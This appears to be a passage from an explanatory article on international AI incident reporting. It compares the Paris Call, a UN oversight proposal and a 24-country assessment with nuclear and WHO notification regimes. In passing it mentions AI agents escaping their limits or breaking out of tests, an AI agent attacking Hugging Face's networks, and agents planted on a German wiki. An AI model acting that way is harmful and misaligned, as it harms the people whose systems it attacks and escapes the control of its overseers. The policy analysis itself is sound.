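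On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it.

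| Arrangement | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | An agreement to set it up | A public start date, contact point or list of incidents that qualify |
| Paris Call | A promise to share alerts | Deadlines, and several of the most important countries and companies |
| UN framework | A request from the Secretary-General | An agreed text |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A founding agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026 | The early-warning and crisis mechanisms that a conference held alongside it called for |
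| OECD incident monitor | A working public database | Any power to make a government or company answer |

Of these five, only the OECD's monitor clearly operates, and it mostly finds incidents that journalists have already reported.

### A comparison of 24 countries

International alerts also depend on what each country collects at home. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, compared public evidence from 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. The sample ranges from the United States, China and Britain to Viet Nam and Ethiopia. For incident reporting, the assessors asked six yes-or-no questions:

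1. Is there an official channel for reporting AI incidents?
2. Does a law or formal rule oblige anyone to report?
3. Does reporting explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or early signs of major risks?
4. Do formal arrangements exist for passing reports between institutions or informing the public?
5. Have officials published records of specific incidents since 2024?
6. Have officials responded to incidents in the country that appear in public databases?

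A country reaches the second-highest tier, A, if it has a channel, a duty and published records. The top tier, S, also requires arrangements for passing on reports, and either near-miss coverage or official responses to incidents in public databases. Only about a quarter of the countries, roughly six, reached either tier, while about two-thirds had stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks and around 40 percent had them for responding to incidents. High-income countries were better prepared overall, though the sample included only three low-income or lower-middle-income countries.

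The assessors counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, so all three have a duty to report. They also allowed state laws to count for the United States. California had a channel and a duty to report by the end of August but had published no record of a report, so its law alone would put the United States in tier B. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, a much narrower duty than reporting an agent that escapes its limits. India has announced a national database of AI incidents, but an announcement would not count as a channel.

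Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, so at most seven, had stable arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. Even that figure may be too high, because a country could reach tier A on this measure without ever having sent another country a warning about a real incident. To reach tier A, it must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and have either a sharing agreement that covers AI or joint guidance with a foreign institution. A country that exchanged real warnings but had joined no exercise would get only a B.

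The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the assessment. One of its three leaders works at Cambridge, but most of the writing group works at Chinese institutions, and China is one of the countries they assessed. Outsiders can check the judgments against the laws because the criteria are published. A "no" means only that the assessors found no public evidence, so an effective confidential channel would score badly.

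### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, and measurements soon pointed to a source in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials in Moscow, who at first denied that there had been an accident. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

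Governments then adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September, and it took effect on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion. If an accident may spread radioactive material that matters for safety in another country, the state responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, then send whatever else would help others protect themselves, such as measurements and weather conditions. Each country also names a contact point available at all hours.

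Countries have obeyed the convention unevenly. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the day of the tsunami in March 2011, but South Korea complained a few weeks later that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without warning it. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and no country admitted to releasing it. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility. It could also have argued that the duty to notify did not apply, because the amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to harm anyone's health. The convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect a suspected site or punish a country that stays silent.

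### Disease outbreaks and unofficial reports

The International Health Regulations, whose current version took effect in 2007, go further by requiring a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must report the event, even if nobody has shown that a disaster is likely.

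The regulations also deal with governments that say nothing:

1. The WHO hears of an outbreak from a newspaper, a doctor or another unofficial source.
2. It assesses the report and asks the government concerned to verify it.
3. The government must reply or acknowledge the request within 24 hours and provide the information it has.
4. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows.

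Checking outbreak reports with governments worked well in April 2009, when the WHO's regional office asked Mexico about news of a respiratory outbreak in Veracruz and got confirmation about a day later. It worked less well in September 2019, after unofficial reports of a suspected Ebola death in Tanzania. The government said the country had no Ebola but did not send samples abroad for confirmation. Eleven days after first hearing of the case, the WHO published what it knew and said that Tanzania had not supplied the requested details.

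The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a local health notice and online reports. It asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January, apparently after the 24-hour limit set by the International Health Regulations. In 2021, an independent panel reviewing the pandemic concluded that the regulations had hindered quick action more than they had helped it.

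Countries that report promptly can suffer for it. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days, although the International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions. An AI agreement would need to prevent similar reactions, such as countries banning all of a developer's models because the developer's government had reported one fault.

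### What would be different for AI

Sweden could detect radiation from Chernobyl and work out roughly where it had come from. But a country whose networks are attacked by an AI agent may not be able to tell whose agent it is, just as Hugging Face could not in July. An international body would therefore often have to ask several governments at once, including those of the likely developers and of the country where the computers used in the attack are located.

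A government can also pass on only what it knows. It usually hears of a nuclear accident quickly because it licenses the reactor, but it may know nothing about a test inside an AI company. If a developer in California took the full 15 days it is allowed to report an incident, and officials forwarded the report within 24 hours, other countries would hear on day 16. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a warning that slow would have come after it ended. A treaty that copied the nuclear convention would therefore do little unless companies also reported incidents to their own governments faster.

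Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI warnings than for health warnings. A warning that explains how an agent broke out of a test could show a rival what an unreleased model can do, or help it exploit a flaw that nobody has repaired. The United States and China will probably share only what they think the other side cannot use against them. They could reduce the problem by sending protective information first, such as which accounts to block or what to look for in network logs, and explaining the cause later. The nuclear convention also puts measurements and protective steps ahead of a full explanation.

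The most useful part of the health regulations to copy would be their procedure for unofficial reports, because outsiders uncovered several of the incidents of 2026. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki took their evidence to Reuters. An international office could have asked the US government to verify it within 24 hours and, if it got no answer, warned other countries to check their own sites. No such office exists for AI. It would be of little use unless the United States and China accepted its questions, and neither has signed even the Paris Call.
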